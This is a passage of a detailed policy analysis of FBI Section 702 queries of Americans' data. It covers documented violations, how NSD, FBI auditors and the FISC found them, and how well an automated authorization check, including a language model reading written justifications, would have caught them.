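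In 2017 the FBI did not require employees to write down a reason for their searches, so some other searches from that year are hard to judge. On 1 December it ran 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers (The Intercept, 2019). Between 7 and 11 December, an FBI official improperly read raw results from 1,600 searches for Americans.

Vetting searches continued for years, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) lists more from the first half of 2020. The FBI ran 697 searches for people due to visit a place whose name is redacted and 330 for employees of one organization whom it might want as sources. It also searched for at least 790 defense contractors. These searches covered data from FISA surveillance other than Section 702, but the government had told the court that practically the same standard applied to Section 702 data.

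Other searches concerned people connected to crimes or unrest. From late 2016 to early 2020, one part of the FBI regularly searched for everyone named in certain homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. On 19 June 2020, FBI staff ran a batch search for 133 people arrested during that summer's protests, to see whether the bureau's databases linked any of them to terrorism. The search also covered other FISA data. In 2021, according to the FISC's opinion of April 2022, one person ran 13 searches for suspects in the January 6 Capitol breach to find out whether they had foreign ties.

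A third group of searches began with a real foreign threat. The April 2022 opinion also describes a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran it said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but NSD found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to that influence. In June 2022 another analyst searched for the surnames of a U.S. senator and a state senator, with nothing to narrow the results. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting both of them, but NSD still judged that the searches failed the standard. The FISC's April 2023 opinion describes the searches for the two legislators. It also describes an October 2022 search with no apparent foreign element, in which an FBI employee searched for the Social Security number of a state judge who had complained to the bureau that a local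 police chief was violating people's civil rights.

The table shows what software could have done with each of these searches under today's rules, which require a written reason and an attorney's approval for every U.S. person query.

| Search | Record lookup | Language model reading the reason | Outside facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 identifiers of people with FBI access | Blocks it, because no attorney approved it | Flags "security vetting" as a reason that names no suspicion | Known foreign contacts of particular employees |
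| 6,800 Social Security numbers | Recognizes the numbers as probably American and asks for approvals | Depends entirely on what the user writes | The case behind each number |
| People named in homicide reports | Blocks it if the user selects crime as the only purpose | Finds no foreign power in the reason | Any contact between a person in the report and a target |
| 133 arrested protesters | Detects one reason for 133 people | Finds an arrest but no foreign link | Evidence about each person from before the search |
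| 13 January 6 suspects | Blocks it without approval | Notices that "to find out about foreign ties" is a question, not a fact | Evidence of a foreign contact |
| 19,000 campaign donors | Detects one reason for 19,000 people | Notices that the reason concerns the campaign, not the donors | The evidence about the eight |
| Senator and state senator | Matches the surnames with a list of officials and asks for the Deputy Director's approval | Suggests a narrower term | The legislators' email addresses or phone numbers |
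| State judge | Misses the judge's office unless it can trace the number to its owner | Finds a complaint but no foreign link | Whose number it is |

In most rows, the lookup stops the search only until an attorney approves it. The decision then depends on how that attorney reads the standard, and at the time of these searches the FBI's lawyers may have read it as loosely as its agents did.

### One reason for thousands of people

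Batch jobs caused much of the noncompliance because a user could attach a single reason to an entire list. According to Just Security, the government argued to the FISC that a batch could meet the standard as a whole even if no search in it would do so alone. Under this argument, if the FBI knew that someone at a company was planning a crime, but not who, it could search for every employee.

The court accepted in 2018 that judging a batch of names as a whole might be reasonable in the abstract, but doubted that it fit the FBI's procedures, which apply the standard to "each query". This approach also makes a search easier to justify as the FBI adds names, even if nobody on the list is any more suspicious. Suppose each name independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning up foreign intelligence. The chance that a batch of *n* names turns up something is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 percent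 for 100 names, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99 percent for 5,000.

Just Security compares this with the argument that NSA could collect phone records in bulk because some relevant records must be among the irrelevant ones. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, and Congress changed the law in 2015.

Software can apply the "each query" reading by requiring separate facts for each term and flagging any text that appears twice. An impatient user could get around the duplicate check with a template that changes only the name, so a model would also have to check whether the reason is just as true of someone else on the list. "Gave money to a campaign that a foreign government is trying to influence" would fail that check because it is true of all 19,000 donors, whereas the evidence about the eight presumably was not.

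The number of names on a list is a poor guide to whether one reason justifies searching them all. NSD found the queries proper even in the huge batch jobs about the Russian cyber threat. A shared reason can be enough if the fact that put each name on the list also connects it to a foreign power. Numbers from a terrorist suspect's phone have that connection, but the forty names from the trade fair in the Denver example don't. A check should therefore examine where a list came from, which is easier to verify than thousands of separate explanations.

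Since September 2023 every batch job has needed an attorney's approval. NSD reviews all of them and has since found only two batch-job queries that failed the standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The approval rule accounts for some of this improvement, but employees also run far fewer batch jobs. The FBI approved 51 between March and May 2022, and 29 in the 21 months from September 2023 to May 2025.

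### Two readings of the same standard

The FBI and NSD understood the standard differently. In October 2018 the FISC held that the FBI's procedures, as applied, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and it cited this difference in understanding as one cause. The government had told the court that the standard was high and had three parts, but the FBI's written procedures did not include those parts. Meanwhile the bureau encouraged its staff "to make maximal use of queries" as long as they followed the rules.

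In August 2019, the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. NSD thought only the searches for seven of them, who had ties to an investigation, were proper. The FBI defended all the searches. The court called the FBI's position "unsupportable" but let the program continue because the FBI had only just begun to require written reasons.

In 2021 the FBI, apparently at the level of its managers, defended further searches that NSD had reported as violations. It argued that:

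- a search for a homicide victim was reasonably likely to find evidence of a crime, because the person was a homicide victim;
- a search for an arrested protester met the standard for evidence of a crime, because the police had arrested the person;
- the protester searches were also likely to find foreign intelligence, because of information suggesting that someone had sent messages about violence against African Americans to various people in the United States on behalf of an outside organization.

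The person who ran the protester searches had not relied on the information in the last argument. The FBI used it afterwards to defend the searches. A check that runs before the search would rule out this kind of defense, since it can use only the facts the user has written down by then.

Under the first two arguments, membership of a group is enough to justify a search, so an agent may search for a murdered man because murder victims as a group are connected to crime. NSD wanted a fact about the man himself that made FISA data, which comes from surveillance of foreign targets, likely to contain something relevant.

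In its September 2021 order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sided with NSD and called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient". One analyst had run 656 searches for people in the United States who were thought to be of particular interest to someone whose name the government redacted. The analyst had no reason to suspect any of these people. The court said these searches "may present a closer case" but accepted NSD's judgment.

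An authorization check has to be built on one of these readings. If the FBI had built one in early 2021 on its managers' interpretation, the software would have approved searches for murder victims in every field office. Its log would also have recorded each search as passing, and officials could have cited the log as evidence of compliance. The court made a similar point about human reviewers, warning that requiring an attorney's approval for large batches might not help if the attorneys shared the mistaken view.

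The FBI's Query Assistant compares drafts with past violation notices, so it should follow NSD's reading. But NSD told the court informally in 2021 that future notices would no longer mention the FBI's disagreement. A disputed search and an indefensible one would therefore have the same label, and software that learns from the notices would learn little about which cases are difficult, although those are the ones it most needs to refer to a person.

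The two sides have since moved closer to agreement. NSD, ODNI and the FBI issued joint guidance with worked examples in November 2021, and the government then wrote the standard more fully into the FBI's procedures. The bureau decided more than 800 disciplinary matters between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. In five of the six, the employee had failed to apply the standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that the FBI's own training gives as examples of what not to do. Those five cases look like carelessness rather than disagreement about the law.

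But the agreement may not last, and the bureau would probably own the software. One protection is a fixed set of test searches, including those for the 16,000 people, the homicide victims and the protesters, with the court's answer attached to each. NSD would run every new version of the check against the set and report any changed answers to the FISC.

### From a menu to a blank box

When the FISC first pressed for written reasons in 2018, it envisioned agents completing a sentence that began "This query is reasonably likely to return foreign-intelligence information because". The court expected this to make employees think about the standard and to give auditors something to check.

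The procedures required a "written statement of facts," but the FBI gave its employees a drop-down menu of common situations, with free text as an option. One entry was for the subject of an open investigation, and another was for a person in contact with the target of lawful collection. Users mostly chose from the menu, and the court doubted that a broad category could amount to the required statement.

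In the Denver example, the consultant and the officer's niece in Ohio are both in contact with the foreign intelligence officer, so the menu entry is true of both. The email in which the consultant promises the drawings justifies searching for him and not for her, but a reviewer can't learn about that email from the entry. A language model couldn't do anything useful with the entry either, because the entry contains no facts specific to the case.

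Free text gives the model something to read, but a claim selected from a menu is easier for software to look up. If a user selects "subject of an open investigation" and enters a case number, a program can check the case management system to see whether the case is open and whether the person is its subject. "In contact with a target" is harder to confirm, because searching the collected messages for that contact would itself be a query. The user would have to supply the message or report where the agent saw the contact. A good form would therefore have fields for the category, the specific facts and the source.

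After the FBI began requiring free-text justifications in the fall of 2021, the share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent that year to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after RISAA. Just Security had predicted that documentation would achieve little. It argued that agents who misunderstood the standard would only write down their misunderstanding, and that overseers read too few searches to notice.

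The later figures count against that prediction, though not decisively, because in the same period the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, began requiring approval for batch searches and introduced new training. RISAA then required NSD to read every search labeled as a U.S. person query, which removed much of the second objection. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written reason probably helped, but says nobody can determine by how much.

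### Searches for evidence of ordinary crime

Before RISAA, the FBI could search Section 702 data purely for evidence of a crime. From 2018 it needed a court order to read the results of some of these searches, but it never sought one. It needed the order when the search used a U.S. person term, was not designed to find foreign intelligence and was part of an open criminal investigation unrelated to national security, unless there was a threat to life.

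Between March and May 2021, the FBI ran more than 1,055,000 queries with U.S. person terms and more than 976,000 with terms for presumed U.S. persons. It told the court that none of these queries had sought only evidence of a crime. Its records had marked 14 that way, but the bureau reviewed them again and decided that none counted. The court wrote that this reporting "strains credulity" and that the FBI was far more likely to be undercounting.

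The system's default probably explains part of the undercount. The software recorded every search as a foreign intelligence search unless the user changed the setting. A zero in the report therefore mainly reflected how few people had changed the setting.

The two million queries make the count of zero searches solely for evidence of a crime look stranger than it was, because most of them probably came from the Russian cyber batch jobs, which did have a foreign intelligence purpose. But the court's suspicion is still reasonable without those jobs. Suppose that only 20,000 queries were separate decisions, and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of seeking only evidence of a crime. The expected number of such searches would be 20, and the chance of there being none would be roughly two in a billion.

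RISAA replaced a difficult question about purpose with a nearly complete ban on crime-only searches. Witnesses from NSD told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the ban has effectively eliminated improper searches of this kind, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that the FBI has reported none since the law passed. This zero is easier to believe than the one from 2021 because an attorney now reads the reason for each U.S. person query in advance, NSD reads it later, and the FBI does record the searches it runs under the exceptions. Prosecutors who need such a search to meet their duty to disclose evidence must first consult NSD.

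A count of stated reasons records only what people wrote, and an agent who wants proof of a consultant's tax fraud can select foreign intelligence as the purpose. To catch this, the check needs a fact that the agent does not supply at the time of the search. The best candidate is the type of case the agent is working on. If the agent's only connection to the consultant is a tax investigation, the software should refer the search for review, however good the written reason sounds. This test fails if the agent is also working on an espionage case involving the consultant, because the agent can then cite a legitimate file.

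### When the honest reason breaks the rules

Conversely, a search with a harmless purpose can break the rules, as some searches for spam did. FBI employees who review intercepted email have to get through marketing emails and mailing lists as well as real messages. In the year after RISAA, one user ran 43 searches to collect this junk and another ran one, so that they could mark it as reviewed and of no interest. The rules required searches to be for foreign intelligence, but these were meant to find messages without any. NSD reported all 44 as violations.

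A strict check would have blocked anyone who gave the true reason and passed anyone who claimed to be looking for foreign intelligence. If a form doesn't list a legitimate purpose, users learn to enter a false purpose, which makes it harder for auditors to notice false entries that hide improper searches.

NSD said that at least the single search would have been lawful under the spam exception of September 2024. A programmer can add the exception to a list of permitted purposes in a few minutes. A model trained on past violations is harder to correct, because somebody has to find and relabel the 44 spam searches still marked as improper in its examples.

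The exception also gives a dishonest user a new excuse, since a spam search needs no link to a foreign power. Software could limit this by refusing the spam purpose for searches on a person's name or private email address. After the search, it could compare the user's actions with the stated purpose. Someone clearing out spam marks hundreds of messages without reading them, so a user who spends ten minutes on one family's messages is not clearing out spam.

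### A judge's warrant instead

Critics of the program would take the decision away from the FBI altogether. In February 2025 a federal district court in New York became the first court to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). Authorities arrested the defendant, a permanent resident, in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government did not disclose until he was in prison that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance.

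An appeals court had already ruled in his case that the government could collect his emails with foreign targets without a warrant. But it regarded a later search of the stored data for his name as a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. It compared this to searching a lawfully seized phone, which still requires a warrant. It also worried that such a large store of messages, open to searches for any American, begins to look "more like a dragnet". It sent the case back because it knew too little about the searches.

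The government then relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies if the surveillance has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would hinder the collection of urgent information. The district court found that the government met the first condition but not the second. The FBI had searched for information about the defendant over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the government's aims. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

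The FISC disagrees and held in 2024 that these searches need no warrant. The New York case was on appeal for a second time in March 2026.

The government's practical reply concerns timing. ODNI says that agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they "may not have probable cause". Kash Patel, the FBI Director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that a warrant requirement could not work in real time. Some evidence supports the worry about delay. FBI witnesses said that requests for sensitive searches, which need the Deputy Director's approval, sometimes waited weeks or months, although attorneys generally handled ordinary requests promptly.

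The number of searches matters too. The FBI ran about 30 U.S. person queries per working day in 2025. But it would need fewer warrants than that if the law required one only to read an American's messages, because many searches find nothing. The New York court similarly treated searches that returned no Section 702 data as harmless.

A warrant requirement would have prevented nearly all the searches in the table. No judge would find probable cause against 19,000 donors just because a foreign government was interested in their candidate. A judge, rather than the FBI or the author of its software, would also interpret the law and decide whether the facts were enough.

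Requiring a warrant would mainly hinder searches meant to protect someone. The two legislators were targets of a foreign service, and the FBI had no reason to suspect them of wrongdoing, so it could not have obtained a warrant however narrow the search. Consent would solve some of these cases. RISAA already requires the FBI to get a member of Congress's consent before searching for that member solely to add to a briefing that warns them of a foreign threat, unless the Deputy Director finds an emergency. Software could check for recorded consent as easily as for a warrant. But asking 19,000 donors is impractical, and asking someone who may secretly be working for the foreign service would be unwise.

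A judge can also spot insufficient facts more easily than false ones, because the facts still come from the FBI. The bureau's rules for individual FISA applications require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general compared 25 applications with their files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, about 20 on average. The files for four more applications were missing or had never existed. The Justice Department later judged almost all the errors to be minor, but the judges who approved those applications had not seen the files.

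## How the violations were found

Like the errors in those FISA applications, the improper Section 702 searches were found by people reviewing them afterwards. Lawyers and auditors read logs, questioned the employees who had run the searches, and occasionally watched them at work. The share of FBI searches they could see depended on the method, and for years it was small.

### Visits to field offices

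Until 2024, NSD relied mainly on reviews of individual FBI offices. Its lawyers get a log of an office's searches over a period of up to 90 days, send the users questionnaires, and interview users and supervisors about particular searches and the investigations behind them. They then give the office's leaders a written report of the violations. NSD usually reviews about twenty to thirty offices a year, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and it used to review some of the smaller ones only once every four years.

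For searches labeled as foreign, NSD told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it planned to review the four largest offices (Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles) every other year and the rest every three or four years. Ninety days is about 12 percent of a two-year cycle and about 6 percent of a four-year cycle. Before RISAA, a search for an American by a small office was similarly unlikely to be reviewed. In April 2023, the FISC noted that NSD could examine only a fraction of the FBI's searches and might have missed serious violations.

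The results also depend heavily on which offices NSD chooses. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion summarized reviews of 17 FBI divisions. NSD read 4,726 searches in one division and none in another, which had none to read. A single division accounted for 46 of the 171 searches that failed the query standard, so the total would have been about a quarter lower if NSD had skipped it.

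For several years after 2008, NSD's reviews found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. The number of violations found began to rise in about 2016. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from worse behavior and how much from better detection, because until 2019 employees did not have to record why they had searched for an American. In November 2020 the court concluded that the FBI's misuse of the query standard was more widespread than previously thought.

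### Reading every labeled search

Under RISAA, NSD's lawyers review every search that an FBI user labeled as concerning a U.S. person, where they previously reviewed a sample. Each week the FBI sends NSD the logs from both of its databases. The lawyers look at each search's term, date, user and written reason, and ask for more information if they need it.

In the year to April 2025, NSD found 127 violations this way among 9,089 searches. In 49 of the violations, the only fault was that the user had no attorney's approval, and 23 of those occurred in the first two months after Congress introduced the rule. Under the old system, NSD might have learned about such a misunderstanding only years later, when the office's turn for review came.

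NSD also checks all batch jobs, sensitive queries and crime-only searches every quarter. It reads every U.S. person query by the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and every U.S. person term that NSA approves for searching.

The weekly review leaves out searches for Americans that a user labeled as foreign, which NSD still only samples. It also leaves out anything the FBI's software did not log, because NSD's lawyers cannot open the databases themselves.

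### The FBI's internal audits

The FBI's own auditors made one of the largest discoveries with a fairly small sample. Almost a fifth of the 2,159 searches in their first study failed the query standard, and that result led to both NSD's follow-up and the court's figure of 278,000.

The inspector general thought the auditors' current review of every labeled search largely duplicated NSD's work and suggested that they cover what NSD does not.

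If two reviewers check the same searches independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose NSD finds 100 violations, the FBI's auditors find 80, and 72 are on both lists. The auditors caught 72 percent of NSD's violations. If they also caught 72 percent of all violations, there were about 111 in total. The two lists together contain 108, so both groups missed about three. The true number would be higher if both groups tend to miss the same violations, such as searches justified with a well-written false reason.

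This calculation would be difficult now because NSD checks the auditors' worksheet before contacting a user, so that employees don't have to answer the same questions twice. The inspector general found that it would often be hard to tell which office had spotted a violation.

### Self-reports and NSA's own reviews

Employees rarely report their own violations. In the year after RISAA, three field offices told NSD about four improper searches for Americans, three with typing errors and one without an attorney's approval. That is about 3 percent of the number NSD found by reading the logs. Some people do not notice their mistakes, and others have a reason to keep quiet, because they can lose access after an improper search. Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues talk about this as "FISA jail".

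Reviews by NSA's inspector general and compliance office uncovered the extent of the improper upstream searches. The government did not mention those reviews at a hearing in early October 2016, when Judge Collyer was about to rule on the program, and told the court about them only later that month. She attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at NSA.

### Questions from the court

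The FISC reviews the government's reports rather than auditing searches itself, and its requests for more information sometimes bring out facts missing from the first report. A software update in November 2020 stopped an FBI system from deleting emails and chats that had no attachments. By September 2024, the government had told the court that the FBI had wrongly kept some 72 million items and that employees had looked at data from 951 Section 702 accounts after its deletion date. The court ordered another report and learned in December that employees had opened 130,514 items overdue for deletion, from all kinds of FISA surveillance, and that the FBI had shared information from them 193 times.

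RISAA requires the court to appoint at least one outside lawyer for each annual review of the program, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. These lawyers, called amici curiae, mainly improve the rules. They are less likely to discover an improper search, because they work mostly from legal filings and the court has to rule within 60 days. In 2018 they proposed that FBI employees write down their reasons before they see the results of a search for an American, and those reasons are now most of what auditors read. In 2025 they warned that new collection on drug trafficking would expose more Americans' information when NSA vets foreign travelers, and the government tightened its limits on sharing that information.

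### How the participants filter came to light

None of these methods exposed the participants filter, because using it left no entry in the logs. NSD's lawyers sometimes watch FBI employees use System 1 during office reviews and training visits, and have noticed several troublesome functions that way. They noticed the filter during a field-office review in August 2024.

The filter had been there since 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In the meantime, Congress had defined the term "query", the FBI had changed its search screens several times, and NSD had read many thousands of logged searches. Assuming NSD reviewed its usual number of offices throughout, it did around 200 reviews before one of its lawyers asked about the filter.

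The employees who used the filter had no reason to report it. They saw it as a quicker way to read messages they had already found, and it existed before the legal definition it turned out to meet. The Board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably small, because the filter almost always showed messages already in the agent's results.

### From the search to the public

The table gives the main cases for which at least some dates are available. A blank cell marks missing information.

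| Conduct | When it happened | When overseers knew | How they found it | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA searches for Americans in upstream data | From 2011 | Court told in October 2016 | Reviews by NSA's inspector general and compliance office | May 2017 |
| Search on 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings and systems | March 2017 | By October 2018 | | October 2019 |
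| Batch search for 133 arrested protesters | June 2020 | By September 2021 | | May 2023 |
| FBI searches behind the 278,000 figure | April 2020 to March 2021 | By April 2022 | FBI internal audit, then NSD's follow-up | May 2023 |
| FBI failure to delete old messages | From November 2020 | By September 2024 | | By September 2025 |
| Searches for two legislators and a state judge | June and October 2022 | By April 2023 | | July 2023 |
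| Unlogged use of the participants filter | 2014 to early 2025 | August 2024 | NSD lawyers on an office review | By September 2025 |
| Searches without the newly required attorney's approval | From April 2024 | Within the following year | NSD's weekly review | By October 2025 |
| One user's 43 searches for spam | Between April 2024 and January 2025 | | NSD office review | By October 2025 |

The public waited about two and a half years to learn of the search on people with FBI access, and almost three years to learn of the one on the protesters. The gaps in the fourth column matter more than these delays to anyone designing a check. Official accounts usually describe the search and the rule it broke, but they often omit what made a reviewer notice it. In those cases, a designer can't tell whether the reviewer needed only the log or also had to hear the user's explanation.

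### What a later reviewer can use

Suppose an FBI agent wants to search for a second man in Denver and writes that, according to an email, the man has promised radar drawings to the foreign intelligence officer. The automated check finds a name, a foreign link, a cited source and an attorney's approval, and lets the search run. Three weeks later an NSD lawyer asks for the email and sees that it is about the original consultant, who has the same surname. Software could also have opened the email, but it would have had to realize that two men were involved, which the lawyer can check by asking the agent.

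Interviews work best soon after the search. Weeks or months later, users often can't remember why they ran it and have to reconstruct the reason from old files, especially if the rules did not require them to write it down.

A reviewer who reads many searches can also see when one person keeps making the same mistake. Between December 2023 and May 2024, one analyst's misunderstanding of the rules more than tripled the FBI's overall rate of violations. A check that evaluates each search separately cannot detect this pattern. Even if it kept a history for each user, someone would still have to identify which earlier searches were wrong.

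A later FISC decision may also turn past conduct into a violation, as the inspector general pointed out. No check can apply a ruling that does not exist yet, but a reviewer with a complete log can judge old searches under the new ruling.

Independence is the hardest of these advantages to build into software the FBI would own. NSD's lawyers work outside the bureau and answer to the court for what they report. They found violations in searches that FBI managers were prepared to defend, and they told the inspector general that they must judge every search themselves rather than rely on the FBI auditors' conclusions.

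### What an automated check needs around it

The logs are the first priority, and the FBI should not hold the only copy. When the Board's staff asked how the 2021 change in default settings had affected searches for foreigners, the FBI could not reconstruct the figures because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff. If NSD received a copy of every log entry as the system created it, the evidence would survive a shutdown.

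Auditors also need to read searches that the check allowed, since a blocked search does no harm. Suppose a check wrongly passes one search in every 500. A random sample of 498 passed searches, the size of NSD's 2024 sample of searches labeled as foreign, would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of these errors. Auditors would have to read about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance. Mistakes also cluster, because one confused employee or badly instructed AI agent can make many of them, so auditors should choose part of the sample by user.

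Auditors should watch people work as a routine task, repeated whenever the software changes, instead of only as a by-product of office visits. Some staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they wanted a practice environment, partly to look for features that might break the rules, but System 1 is too old to include one. An AI agent has no screen to watch, but an auditor could replay its recorded steps in a test database to see which messages it opened.

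The FBI and the inspector general disagree about whether to keep records of refused requests. The inspector general recommended that the FBI record every request for the Deputy Director's approval of a sensitive query, along with the outcome. In a September 2025 letter, the FBI's general counsel replied that only approved requests lead to searches, so tracking the others would take resources "without providing any further privacy protection benefits". The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough.

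The inspector general has the better argument. Abbate, the former Deputy Director, remembered refusing "several" requests, while another witness thought it was "two or three". Without a list, no one can check whether the FBI treats similar requests alike, or whether an employee turned down by one official waited and asked the next. An automated check would also remove most of the objection about cost.

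Finally, someone must have a duty to report what the auditors find, as NSD does now. But reporting can fail for technical reasons. NSA must tell NSD and ODNI within five business days of learning that a target is in the United States or is a U.S. person. In August 2024 it began moving these reports to a new system. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, late notices rose from 63 in the three months to August to 889 in the next three.

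The court's March 2025 order requires NSA to promptly report any change to its rule that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the agency shares it, and any case in which it shared information without that review. This is a useful model for overseeing an automated check. The FBI could likewise have to report any change to the check's rules and any violation the check let through.

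### Who does the auditing

The FBI's national security audit unit had three employees and three contract auditors during the inspector general's review. The Board's staff later counted seven auditors. Candidates for the unit's vacancies were undergoing background checks when the new administration froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The unit has no lawyer of its own. By mid-2025 it had started ten audits and finished five.

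When Attorney General William Barr authorized the office in 2020, he specified that an Assistant Director should lead it. Its Assistant Director resigned soon after the FBI announced the office's move into the Inspection Division, and an acting section chief took over. The Board's staff say the office's work and staffing have not changed. But the Inspection Division also investigates employees suspected of deliberate misuse, so agents may now be more guarded when auditors email them questions.

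NSD's capacity is also limited. It reassigned staff in 2024 to read every labeled search, and it has said it may revise its plans for office reviews because of staffing and competing work. Scaling back those reviews would reduce coverage of searches labeled as foreign, which nobody approves beforehand.

Outside oversight is not much stronger. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lacked a quorum, so it published its 2026 assessment as a staff report without a vote. RISAA lets certain members of Congress attend FISC proceedings or send staff, but the staff must accept Justice Department rules that forbid taking notes and exclude observers from some portions.

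RISAA's requirement to audit every labeled search was due to end on 20 April 2026, or sooner if the Attorney General certified to Congress that the FBI had its own process for auditing them all. The inspector general recommended that NSD continue the audits regardless of any change in the law, and the FBI's general counsel wrote that the bureau would keep working with NSD to review every such search, but neither statement binds NSD. Congress extended Section 702 until June 2026, but it is unclear whether the audit requirement was extended with it, or whether NSD has read every labeled search since April.

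NSD must still report the violations it discovers, but that rule does not set how many searches NSD has to read. If NSD went back to sampling, it would probably report fewer violations, even if FBI employees made as many mistakes as before.

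## Scoring a check against the recorded violations

From 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, NSD read all 9,089 searches that FBI employees had labeled as being about a U.S. person and found that 127 broke a rule. This is the best set of cases for testing an authorization check, because NSD's lawyers judged the lawful searches as well as the unlawful ones. Most of the older violations came from samples or single incidents, so nobody can say how often a check would have interfered with the lawful searches around them.

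### The 127 violations

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists 68 searches that failed the query standard, 49 without an attorney's approval, three with a weak written reason and nine sensitive searches without the approval they needed, for a sum of 129. Two of the nine sensitive searches had expired attorney approvals, and the groups add up to 127 only if those two are already among the 49.

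| Violation | Searches | Test that would catch it | Result before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped search term | 37 | Lookup | Caught if the approval form has the right spelling |
| Missing limiter, or a variant of the approved term | 13 | Lookup | Caught |
| Too few facts behind the search | 18 | Legal judgment | Depends on the model or the attorney |
| No attorney's approval, or an expired one | 49 | Lookup | Caught |
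| Weak written reason in a claimed emergency | 3 | Legal judgment | Missed, because emergency searches run first |
| Sensitive search not marked as sensitive | 7 | Lookup | Caught, because the form and the search disagree |

The last two columns are inferences from the inspector general's descriptions. NSD recorded which rule each search broke and had no reason to assess whether software would have detected the violation. Some cases could go in another row. For example, one of the 18 searches without enough facts failed because the user got the search syntax wrong, which a program might detect sooner than a lawyer would.

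On this sorting, lookups would catch 106 of the 127 violations, or 83 percent, and the other 21 need legal judgment. Recognizing identifiers would catch none, but only because this test finds Americans whom users have labeled as foreign, and NSD was reading searches that users had labeled as American. A designer who tuned a check on these cases alone would see that this test never caught anything and might remove it.

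The 83 percent figure holds only if the software has the current rules. RISAA's approval requirement applied from the day the law passed, but the FBI changed its search software over the following months. A check still using the rules from before the law would have passed every search that lacked an approval, and 23 of the 49 such searches came in the first two months. If lookups missed those 23, they would catch 83 of the 127 violations, or 65 percent. Employees are most likely to misunderstand a rule when it is new, which is also when the software is most likely to be out of date.

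The score also assumes that the software can read the approval forms, which System 1 does not store. The software can detect the typing errors, the missing limiters and the unmarked sensitive searches only by comparing the search with the form. Without the forms, it could confirm only that the user had typed an attorney's name and a date. It would catch at most 49 violations, and fewer if any of those users had entered a name without asking the attorney.

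Catching some violations protects people more than catching others. The 49 unapproved searches all met the query standard, so if software had blocked them, an attorney would probably have approved them and the FBI would have run them a little later. Blocking a mistyped search protects someone the user didn't mean to search for, although most mistyped searches return nothing. In the 18 searches without enough facts, the FBI looked for an American without a good reason. A lookup would have stopped at most one of these, the one with the syntax error. An attorney had presumably approved most of the 18, so a model would have had to flag searches that had already passed legal review.

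### Counting by search and by decision

The same software scores very differently on the violations of 2017 to 2021. For nine of the cases described earlier, the record gives both the approximate number of searches and the reason for them. The largest cases involved 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings and systems, 19,000 campaign donors, and 16,000 people searched in August 2019. The smallest involved 13 suspects in the January 6 attack. The nine cases total about 107,600 searches, excluding 15 that NSD thought proper.

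All nine failed because they lacked supporting facts, and a lookup cannot detect that problem. The FBI also had no general approval rule at the time for a lookup to enforce.

Adding the nine cases to the recent violations gives two totals:

| Unit of counting | Violations | Caught by lookups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | about 107,700 | 106 | 0.1 percent |
| Decisions | 130 | 100 | 77 percent |

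The second row counts each old case as one decision. It also counts the seven unmarked sensitive searches as one, because the same user put them all on a single form. It counts every other recent violation separately, although some users may have repeated a mistake. A company selling such a check could honestly quote the 77 percent, and an opponent the 0.1 percent.

The count by search is closer to the number of people whose names or numbers the FBI looked up, so it is the better measure of harm. A designer could start with software that holds searches whenever a user attaches the same reason to 100 or more terms. This would stop most of the 107,600 searches without any legal judgment. The FBI chose the same threshold in June 2021, when it began requiring an attorney's approval for large batch jobs. The test would hold eight of the nine cases and miss only the one involving 13 suspects from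 January 6.

The check would also hold the batch jobs about the Russian cyber threat, which contained about 1.9 million searches that NSD found proper, so only about 5 percent of the searches it held would be improper. But an attorney reviews each batch as a single request and would see eight improper batches alongside several proper ones. Counting decisions instead of searches therefore gives a better estimate of the attorney's workload.

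Batch jobs also complicate the scoring. Suppose an analyst searches for fifty phone numbers in one batch but has no good reason to search for two of them. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, all fifty searches then count as violations. A check that removed those two numbers before the batch ran would prevent fifty recorded violations by stopping two searches.

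The FBI ran 673 searches in batch jobs in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025, so a few noncompliant batches could again account for most of the recorded violations. NSD told the Board's staff that the few batch violations since September 2023 generally came from misunderstandings between the user and the attorney about which search design the attorney had approved. Software that compared the batch with the approval form could catch such violations.

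### Lawful searches that a check would stop

A check that stops many lawful searches has a cost that the catch rate leaves out. Suppose it catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly stops 5 percent of lawful searches. Applied to the year's 9,089 searches, of which 1.4 percent broke a rule, it would stop:

- 90 percent of 127 violations, or about 114;
- 5 percent of 8,962 lawful searches, or about 448.

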